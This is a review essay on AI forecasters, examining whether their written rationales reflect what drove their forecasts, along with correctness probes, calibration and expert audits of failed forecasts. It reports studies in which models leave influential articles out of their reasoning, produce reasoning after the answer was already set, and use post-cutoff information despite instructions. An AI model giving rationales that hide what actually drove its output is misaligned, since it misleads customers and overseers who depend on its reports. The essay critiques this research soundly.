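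They also generated up to 128 traces per question. For one model and a hint that cited a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90%. If the traces were independent, a chance of only 13% per trace would be enough to produce that figure. With hints hidden in metadata or in marks next to the answers, extra traces hardly helped.

The distinction between an incomplete rationale and an unfaithful one matters less to a customer than to someone studying how models reason. If the rationale leaves out a market price that changed the forecast, the customer will be misled, however accurate the rest of the text is.

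### Removing one article

AI forecasters work from ordinary news rather than the artificial hints used in exam questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, reports three experiments on two forecasting models from the company Eternis, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most of the team works at Eternis or Goodfire. Goodfire develops tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in finding that written reasoning is inadequate. Its AI research platform carried out the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

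The questions came from the set that Chandak and colleagues generated from news reports. They require a short answer, such as the court where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear, rather than a yes or no. The prompt usually includes several news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and its confidence in it.

In the removal experiment, the researchers took 354 questions and left out one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran every prompt three times and averaged the stated confidence. In 460 comparisons (35%), the average changed by more than five percentage points.

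They then measured how much the reasoning had changed, using a similarity score that combines the share of words two texts have in common with the similarity of their character sequences. Because traces differ from run to run, they first compared the three traces from the original prompt with one another. In 107 of the 460 comparisons (23%), the traces written without the article differed from the originals no more than the originals differed from one another. Across all 1,303 comparisons, the change in confidence and the change in the text had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

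Sarfati and colleagues call the 107 cases "stealth influence", meaning that an article changed the forecast but the reasoning didn't show its influence. That may be true of many of the cases, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

Three runs per prompt is very few. If a model's confidence in the same question varies from run to run with a standard deviation of between six and seven points, luck alone would push 35% of the comparisons past the five-point threshold. Sarfati and colleagues set out to check whether the shifts exceeded this kind of variation, but their account of the removal experiment gives no result. With 30 runs per prompt, the same amount of variation would push fewer than 1% past the threshold. If some of the 460 shifts were luck, the reasoning had no influence to report in those cases. (The researchers also measured the model's internal activity,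 which usually shifted in the same direction as the stated confidence, even in the 107 cases.)

The experiment also measures the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, not the probability of a fixed event. If removing an article changes the answer from one court to another and the model is 50% confident in both, the experiment records no change even though the forecast is different. The average confidence can also change because one of three runs happened to name a different court.

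The similarity score can misjudge how much the reasoning changed because it compares vocabulary. In a trace of 300 different words, replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses the conclusion but leaves more than 99% of the vocabulary the same. Rewriting the same argument in other words can look like a big change. The score can also miss cases where removing an article had no effect on the reasoning. In about half of those cases, chance alone would make the traces look more different than usual. The 107 cases found could therefore be half of about 214, or 47% of the 460.

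The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that this model's reasoning doesn't reliably show which articles mattered, but we shouldn't treat the 23% as the rate at which it hides their influence. A better test would use yes-or-no questions, run each prompt more times, and have a reader judge whether the argument changed.

### Inserting a false article

In their injection experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the articles and also judged whether the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning cited them and accepted their claims. The table combines these judgements with whether the forecast adopted the false evidence. Its last figure is the remainder after subtracting the others from 489.

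| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adopts the false evidence | 397 questions (81.2%) | 12 (2.5%) |
| Forecast resists it | 72 (14.7%) | 8 (1.6%) |

The false article misled the model on 84% of the questions, but the model almost always cited it. This slightly overstates how often the model disclosed the article's influence, because a question counted as "mentioned" if any of three runs cited the article. On the questions where the model was misled, it used the article without citing it in 3.8% of individual runs.

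The measured rate at which the model hides an article's influence is far higher for real articles than for false ones, but Sarfati and colleagues warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable because they are shares of different groups. The measurements also differ, since having a judge look for any mention of an article detects openness more easily than scoring the similarity of whole texts. The model is also less likely to stay silent about a made-up report that directly answers the question, because such a report is hard to use without repeating it. A real article may only make an answer the model already favoured seem a little more probable.

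A trace that openly cites a false article is faithful, even though the forecast is bad. That faithfulness is still useful, because a reader can look up the article and discover that nobody else reported the event. Sarfati and colleagues found that the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality, so the reader has to check the article.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) also finds that a single fake news article can change the forecasts of such systems. It considers separately whether a rationale bases its conclusion on the reported event and whether it expresses doubt that the event is real. A rationale that relies on the event without expressing doubt discloses its source but gives a hurried reader no reason to check that source.

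### Forecasting without written reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model needs its reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately, and compared these answers with its most common answer when it could reason freely. They ran each version ten times per question.

| Questions | Same answer with and without reasoning | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
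|---|---|---|
| Main test set (302) | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 (491) | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 (330) | 56% | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points, and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and returned the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident, concentrating probability on the leading answer for two thirds of the questions. Sarfati and colleagues could let the model skip its reasoning on questions where the forced answers pointed clearly to one candidate, which cut the generated text by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

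The confidence result is the most relevant to calibration. In a typical trace, the model weighs considerations for and against, then gives a figure such as 60%. If it gives nearly the same figure without that weighing, the written argument can't have produced the figure. The remaining third of the answers don't show that reasoning changed the model's answer either, because two batches of reasoned answers may also disagree. A single run of the smaller model matched the most common of that model's ten answers at most 66% of the time.

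The forecasts can still be well grounded, because the model had already read the question, the background and any articles when it gave its forced answer. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. A chess player, for example, may see the right move immediately and explain it correctly afterwards. The articles certainly matter to these models. When an article contained the correct answer, the smaller model was right 86 to 94% of the time, compared with 26 to 33% otherwise.

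A small gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, because reasoning can correct some answers and make about as many others wrong. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on the written reasoning more than they did in any other question set except algebra.

Larger models behave the same way on some questions but not on others. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and forced an answer each time. Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the same unfinished text and tried to predict the answer. On a general-knowledge exam, the forced answers were already accurate at the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text.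 On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started near chance and improved along with the monitor's predictions.

Boppana and colleagues summarize this as the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means that the text and the answer develop together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the exam and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show. (Boppana and Sarfati worked on both this study and the one on forecasting, so the two aren't fully independent.)

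The forecasting questions resemble the exam in this respect, but possibly for a different reason. On the exam, the models already have the answer. In the forecasting experiment, when the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates, and more reasoning about the same articles would not supply it.

A system that searches while it reasons could give quite different results, because its text helps decide what it reads next. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, the model lowered its forecast from 65% to 28% after writing that static websites take years to update. Stopping that run just before and just after the argument, and having the model submit a forecast each time, would show whether the argument mattered. A drop from about 65% to 28% would mean the text made the difference, while 28% both times would mean the model had settled on the lower number before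 it wrote down the reason. A single run wouldn't be enough, but a provider could repeat the test cheaply from a saved copy of the search results.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint tests look for failures in a model's explanations, and they become less informative as newer models stop being swayed by the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for successes instead. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

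In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then sees a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain, and predicts the model's answer. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

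$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% accuracy scores one third, because the explanation removed a third of the mistakes. A score of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five other language models served as observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and removed 11 to 37% of their mistakes. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

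A perfect score isn't possible, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 78%. The explanations scored 36%, a little under half of that.

A good explanation of the case might help an observer even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher in all five model families. For the GPT-5 models, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

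Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are consistent, so they are probably at least partly right. But an outsider's explanation provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned didn't depend on that knowledge. The observers may have learned which features a competent model would weigh heavily, and those features may be largely the same across models.

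*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model's account of a human decision may help predict the choice and still be a rationalization. It argues that researchers should credit the account as an explanation only if it does something that a skilled narrator who knew only the outcome could not. Swapping in other models' explanations is a test of this kind, and the models' own explanations passed it by a small margin.

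The averages also include cases where all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. These made up about 7% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue. Explanations removed only 6% of the observers' mistakes on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

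Some of the tasks are loosely forecasts, such as whether an employee will leave or a cancer will return. But each case consists of a short list of features, so an explanation can give a rule that applies easily to the next case. News forecasts have no such list. To run a comparable test on an AI forecaster, researchers could move the deadline from June to December or change a poll from 52% to 47%, then have people predict the new probability from the old rationale. If the rationale emphasizes how little time is left, people should expect a noticeably higher probability with the later deadline. If the AI's forecast hardly changes, time mattered less than the rationale suggested.

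### What a reader can check in a trace

Even when a trace may not be faithful to the system's reasoning, a reader can check parts of it against outside evidence, and the sources are the most useful parts to check. If the trace cites a fabricated article, a reader can look the article up, whereas a bare 70% gives no sign that the system relied on it.

A trace can also show that the system misread the question. Some bots in Metaculus's tournaments mistakenly treated an open question as already resolved. A reader who knows that a bill hasn't passed would spot this error in a sentence such as "the bill passed in March". *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, and attributes this to three mistakes: drifting from the question's definitions, anchoring on rumours, and giving recent events too much weight. A reader can check a trace for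 all three. For example, if the question asks whether a company will *complete* a merger by June and the trace discusses only whether it will *announce* one, the forecast probably answers the wrong question.

Arithmetic is even easier to check. A trace contains an error if it lists three necessary steps, assumed to be independent, at 80% each and ends with a forecast of 70%, because the product is 51%.

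Comparing reasoning traces can also reveal differences between systems that look alike. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of the live benchmark Prophet Arena, a language model rated forecasters' reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same for extracting evidence and similarly for choosing sources, but GPT-5 scored much higher for combining the evidence. However, a language model that grades text can judge only whether the argument is sound, not whether the argument produced the forecast.

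An error in a trace counts against a forecast even if the trace is unfaithful. Suppose the trace misreads a deadline. If the error influenced the forecast, the forecast is suspect. If it didn't, something else produced the forecast, and the trace gives no reason to believe it. But a flawless trace doesn't show that a forecast is sound, because it may leave out whatever drove the forecast. In the backtests by Li and colleagues, nearly all traces looked free of later information, although the scores showed that the models had used it.

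For an important forecast, a provider could run the removal test on that forecast alone. With five articles and 30 runs for each version, this takes 180 runs, including 30 with nothing removed. The customer would learn which articles the number depends on without relying on the rationale. To catch pairs of articles that report the same fact, the provider would also have to remove each of the ten possible pairs, which takes another 300 runs. But the test can't remove what the model learned in training, so it can't rule out that the forecast depends mainly on that knowledge.

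## Measurements inside the model

Developers with access to a model's weights can measure its internal activity while it works on a question. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is correct, without changing the model.

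Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic explored an earlier version of this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. The models did this well, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. The probes worked much worse on a comparable model without long reasoning.

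### How a probe produces a probability

Sarfati and colleagues applied probes to forecasting. They had the 8-billion-parameter Eternis forecaster answer a large set of questions with known outcomes. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. They then recorded the activations at one of the forecaster's 36 layers across the prompt and the reasoning.

Texts differ in length, so the next step, called pooling, condenses the activations into a fixed number of values. The simplest way is to average them over all tokens. Another is a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens matter. A third, covariance pooling, measures how pairs of patterns in the activations vary together over the text. The probe multiplies each pooled value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

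$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A total of 0 gives 50%, and 0.85 gives 70%. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a proper scoring rule, which is $-\ln p$ for right answers and $-\ln(1-p)$ for wrong ones.

The result is a level of confidence in the forecaster's own answer, such as the name of a court. None of these tests covers yes-or-no questions, which most of the live evidence comes from.

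### Results on forecasting questions

Sarfati and colleagues compared the probes with the models' stated confidence. They also tested two general-purpose GLM models that had no special training for this task.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis forecaster, 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
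| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The Eternis forecaster was nearly calibrated when it stated probabilities below 50%, but badly overconfident above that. Answers to which it assigned 93% were right 70% of the time, and those to which it assigned 75% were right only 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the observed frequencies over the whole range.

The probe's advantage shrank on other sources. On sports questions, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the probe was still better calibrated (0.140 compared with 0.178), but its error had tripled.

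The test's 3,020 answers come from only 302 questions, with ten answers each. If correctness has a correlation of about 0.5 between answers to the same question, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an average ECE of 0.04 to 0.05 by chance. The probe's entire ECE of 0.044 could therefore be due to chance, and small differences between probes on this test are meaningless.

The other feature favours the probe. The researchers tried three kinds of pooling at 36 layers and seven points in the text, 756 combinations in all, and picked the covariance probe at layer 21 because it did best on the same 302 questions they used to report the results. This probably overstates the probe's performance only slightly, since neighbouring layers gave similar results. For the GLM models, they made the choice using separate questions, so those results avoid this bias.

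### Would a simple correction do as well?

The probe was trained on thousands of graded answers, but the stated confidence was not corrected using those grades. A fairer comparison would first correct the stated confidence with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. For the Eternis forecaster, this might close much of the gap, because the stated confidence already ranks answers as well as the probe does.

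Platt scaling may be too rigid here. A Platt curve that lowers 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% also lowers 30% to about 16%, although the forecasts below 50% were already nearly right. Isotonic regression could lower only the high forecasts.

Other studies have made this kind of comparison on exam-style questions. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter model's stated confidence from 0.568 to 0.008. Confidence can have an ECE near zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the Brier score is more informative here. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that, after Platt scaling, confidence measures based on the model's output generally had a lower ECE than probes, but a simple probe kept the best Brier score.

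Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, then had each model try the question 100 times. The table gives the average squared gap between confidence and the share of right answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The last column shows on how many of seven question sets the probe did better than corrected confidence.

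| Model | Stated | Stated, after isotonic regression | Probe | Sets where the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0 |

Eternis built its forecaster from Qwen3-8B, so the Qwen3-8B result suggests that correcting the forecaster's stated confidence alone wouldn't match the probe. But the forecaster's later training may have improved its stated confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the corrected confidence was the better choice, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

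The mathematics test by Sarfati and colleagues also gave mixed results. It used 580 answers to 145 competition problems, which were harder than the problems the probe was trained on. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative, a corrected measure based on the probabilities of the model's words. For a version trained with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, corrected stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.143. The probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones for both versions.

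The strongest evidence that a probe can add to stated confidence on forecasts comes from GLM-4.5-Air. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated confidence. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order would not raise the second figure, because AUROC depends only on that order. The probe might have had an unfair advantage if it could pick up a probability the model had already written in its reasoning, but when the researchers excluded those cases, the difference in AUROC was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar exclusion left only 423 answers and a difference of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

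### Does the model know more than it states?

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is a failure of self-report rather than self-knowledge. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the same case for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weights were nearly at right angles, so Miao and Ungar infer that the models store accuracy and stated confidence separately.

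A right angle between two probes' weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one probe uses only the first of two activations and the other uses only the second. Their weights are at right angles, but if the two activations rise and fall together, the probes will nearly always agree. The Eternis forecaster's stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did, so it isn't detached from accuracy.

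*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that stated confidence draws on an internal evaluation. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They copied the activations from just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The model then stated lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer were unchanged. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result right after the answer and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The main experiments allowed no written reasoning, so they don't show how a forecaster arrives at its number after reasoning at length in writing.

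"Knowing" can also mean very little here. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) counts a model as having the relevant knowledge if a linear probe can identify the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did so more often than the models answered correctly. But a probe also learns from the marked answers it is trained on. If a forecaster usually gets court venues wrong, a probe can learn to give a low probability whenever the question is about a court venue. It can do this even if the forecaster has no sense of its own weakness, just as a person could with a list of the forecaster's past mistakes.

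Much of what probes pick up seems to be the difficulty of the question. On the Eternis forecaster, probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried to predict one model's mistakes from another model's activations for the same question. On full test sets, this generally worked about as well as using the model's own activations. The model's own activations had an advantage of around 5% on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but no advantage in mathematics.

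*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations could help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so they carry information beyond the question's difficulty. That information may be the model's opinion of its answer rather than the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with right answers that a model had rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it had endorsed. Probes trained on the usual contrast between right and wrong answers often gave the endorsed wrong answers higher scores, whereas a probe for correctness should score the right answers higher. Lu selected cases where truth and opinion conflict, so the results don't show how common such cases are, and the four models had at most 14 billion parameters.

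The limit is more obvious for forecasts, since no activation can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A probe estimates how often the model was right in the past when its activations looked similar. If the model confidently accepts a false report, the probe's estimate may well rise with the model's confidence.

### A check on the written reasoning

In the experiments that removed or inserted one article, Sarfati and colleagues also measured how much a probe's estimate changed. The estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 83.6% of all 1,792 cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but the reasoning showed no unusual change. The size of the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the change in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning text.

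These two correlations aren't a fair comparison because the 0.57 includes the 489 cases with an inserted false article, which misled the model most of the time, while the 0.22 covers only removals. Large shifts in both measures after a false article would raise the first correlation even if the probe tracked removals less well.

Agreement in the 107 cases also doesn't prove that the missing article caused the shifts, since some may be due to chance. If the probe's estimate and the stated confidence come from the same three runs, random variation will move both together. Comparing two batches of runs with identical prompts would show how often the probe and the forecast agree by chance alone.

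The study's term for its probes, "lie detectors", is too strong. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. The experiments tested neither belief nor intent, and omitting an article from the reasoning is not the same as denying its use. The researchers also trained the probe to predict whether answers were right, not whether reasoning was honest.

The probe can't identify the silent cases by itself, either. Among cases with equally large changes in the forecast, its estimate moved by an average of 0.065 in the silent cases and 0.088 in those where the reasoning changed. An auditor would still have to compare the texts, and would already know from the two stated forecasts that the forecast had moved. The probe is more useful as a second measurement of that movement, and it can provide an estimate partway through the reasoning, before the model answers.

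Changing a model's activations gives better evidence of cause than measuring them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study that pushed two models' activations in the direction a correctness probe had found. This didn't consistently make the models more accurate, so the probe's signal may accompany correct reasoning without contributing to it. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, had more success when they amplified internal features linked to awareness of dates. This substantially reduced the models' use of information from after the forecast date on forecasting prompts. Simple instructions to forget such information had failed to prevent its use in backtests. Changing the features that seemed to represent the later information itself had no effect.

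### Who can use a probe

Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. Alur and colleagues, for example, could not have added one to their system because it used OpenAI's o3, whose weights aren't public. Customers who buy forecasts therefore depend on the provider for the probe's measurements as well as the forecasts.

Training a probe also requires many questions with known outcomes. Each GLM probe was trained on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions, and each new model requires a new probe. The rise in error on Al Jazeera questions is consistent with *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that probes for truthfulness generally failed on tasks they weren't trained on. Questions about the next decade have no outcomes to train on yet, and a probe trained on this month's news may be no better calibrated on them than the model's stated number.

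The forecasting results also come from Goodfire and Eternis, which have an interest in the method. Anyone can download the GLM models, so an independent group could repeat the tests on them. Those tests should include recalibrated stated confidence in the comparison.

Even a well-calibrated probe's estimate applies only to one answer from one run. If a provider averages ten runs, mixes in a market price and moves the result further from 50%, the published probability needs a separate calibration check against outcomes.

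## Expert audits of written forecasts

Few customers can run a probe on the forecasts they buy, but they can ask an expert to read the explanations. The expert can't learn from the text alone what produced the number, but may still notice that the number doesn't fit the argument next to it, or that something important is missing from the argument.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind by the company FutureSearch. The audit uses Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a backtest of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 about events in the rest of that year. The team stored about 10,000 web pages per question so that every system can search the same material. Each run leaves a record of the system's searches, the pages it read, its reasoning and its final rationale.

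The most accurate of four single agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a plain prompt and had a Brier score of 0.131. The team also built a stronger forecaster that used methods such as averaging several runs and recalibrating the result. It scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set, where the Opus agent scored 0.130.

Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the Opus agent's failures, roughly the worst 5% of its forecasts by Brier score and the 5% on which it did worst compared with the stronger forecaster. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24 and judged most of the forecasts high quality. The team kept an error only if a second run repeated it.

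Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets bad scores when unlikely events happen, so a collection of failures can contain this few errors. The two lists of failures also can't have overlapped much, since each contained about 70 questions. On most of the Opus agent's worst forecasts, then, the stronger forecaster wasn't far enough ahead to put the question on the other list, probably because many of those outcomes were simply surprising.

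Some of the 24 errors were about probability: the agent showed that an extreme version of an event was unlikely, then gave too low a probability to the milder version that the question asked about. Others were about motives. For example, the agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on reusing materials by the end of the year, because the chamber had repeatedly put off the vote. The agent didn't mention in its rationale that Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and that hosting gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit.

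### The New York turnout forecast

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a forecast from the audit that seems to contradict its rationale. The question was whether New York's mayoral election in November 2025 would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many ballots as primaries. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, called the result "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% probability. Turnout exceeded two million. Schwarz thinks the agent backed away from a conclusion it had worked out correctly.

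A reader could have noticed before the election that the agent's objection doesn't justify 25%. If the estimate of 1.34 million has a standard deviation of 200,000, the chance of exceeding 1.3 million is about 58%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance only to 54%. Doubt about the ratio can't bring the chance below 50% without a reason to expect a lower ratio.

Something else must have lowered the forecast. According to FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, the agent relied on the fact that no mayoral election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001. That article attributes the low forecast to too much trust in history, while Schwarz, writing for the same company about the same forecast, blames the agent for not trusting its own arithmetic. Both could be right, because the agent may have fallen back on the historical record instead of its calculations.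 But the first explanation would lead a developer to have the agent ask whether an old pattern still holds, and the second to have it stand by its calculations.

The calculation was also much less accurate than it looks. Turnout was above two million, so the true ratio was more than 1.8, not 1.22. The agent was right that the ratio was unstable, and the same remark would have looked like good judgement if turnout had collapsed.

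Schwarz found a few similar cases. In one, the agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although it had described in its rationale the route by which the council adopted one in November. He calls the pattern rare, so these cases are weak evidence that language models hedge in general.

### An overconfident forecast

The agent also erred in the other direction. One question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. A two-week warning strike had begun on 13 October, too early to count. The agent gave a probability of 72%, and 75% in a second run. It relied heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back", although he had also said at the same press conference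 that the union would meet again before deciding.

The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December. The stronger forecaster had given 30%, citing progress in the talks, the union's habit of allowing a grace period and the Christmas closure of universities.

The trace shows that the agent read about the planned meeting and noted it down, then left it out of its final analysis. Halfway through, the agent also wrote that the warning strike already settled the question as "yes", a mistake it corrected two steps later. Neither the meeting nor the mistake appears in the rationale. An auditor who sees only rationales can't tell whether an agent missed a fact or found it and ignored it. Wang and colleagues therefore designed FABench to record every research step with dated evidence, so that auditors can trace failures to their sources.

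### What reading failures can't show

Reading failed forecasts is a good way to find faults. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 66% of the bot makers who won prizes in autumn 2025 reviewed logs or bad forecasts by hand, and several caught mistakes with units or dates this way. Such bugs need fixing even if they are rare.

A habit of reasoning, by contrast, may help more often than it hurts. Suppose an agent overrides its own calculation on 100 questions, which improves the forecast on 70 and worsens it on 30. An audit of its worst forecasts would find examples only among the 30. Advising the agent to trust its calculation would then make the other 70 forecasts worse. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their audit, which left out forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

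Hindsight makes this worse. Once two million people have voted, the argument for high turnout looks obviously right and the doubts look timid. Liptay and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using the stronger forecaster for comparison, since it wrote its rationales without access to the outcomes. But they chose the questions by comparing scores, which depend on the outcomes. If the Nigerian lecturers had gone on strike, a forecast of 72% would have scored better than one of 30%, and the same rationale from the stronger forecaster would have looked naive. Its better overall record suggests it will be right more often when the two disagree, but can't show which is right in any single case. The researchers also concede that they may have fitted this forecaster too closely to the BTF-2 questions.

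Reading only successes misleads in the opposite direction. FutureSearch tested the newer Claude Opus 5 on a successor benchmark, BTF-3, and checked the model's largest wins for signs of leakage. Most were correctly sceptical "no" forecasts on questions with a deadline. Someone who read only those wins would conclude that scepticism is a strength, but it looks like a weakness in the Brazilian and New York cases.

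Across all questions, the calibration part of the Opus 4.6 agent's Brier score was 0.005, so its probabilities were typically about seven percentage points off. Forecasts like the one for New York are clearly unusual.

Liptay and colleagues also compared rationales across the whole benchmark, so the comparison did not select cases by outcome. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten themes by prominence in each rationale. Considering how the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three themes in 38% of the stronger forecaster's rationales and 10% of the Opus agent's. This does not show that the habit makes forecasts better, because the stronger forecaster wrote its rationales to a set structure, which the team says probably influenced the ranking, and it had other advantages such as averaging.

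A better audit would draw forecasts at random and hide the outcomes from the readers. Outsiders can already do this for the stronger forecaster, because FutureSearch has published its rationales for the BTF-2 questions together with the research behind them. (The company sells forecasts from the same system, which is another reason for outsiders to check it.)

### Calculating the forecast from the explanation

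Auditors of ordinary rationales have to look for gaps between the argument and the number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that builds the forecast so that the number follows from the argument by arithmetic.

The agent starts by looking for a standard quantitative model that suits the question, such as a formula for share prices. It searches for the inputs that the model needs and computes a base probability $p_0$. If no model fits, it estimates $p_0$ from its reading. It then looks for factors that the base doesn't already cover and gives each one an odds multiplier $m$, above 1 if the factor favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". The forecast $p$ follows from

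$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n.$$

This is Bayes' rule, provided each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. The factors must also be independent given the outcome.

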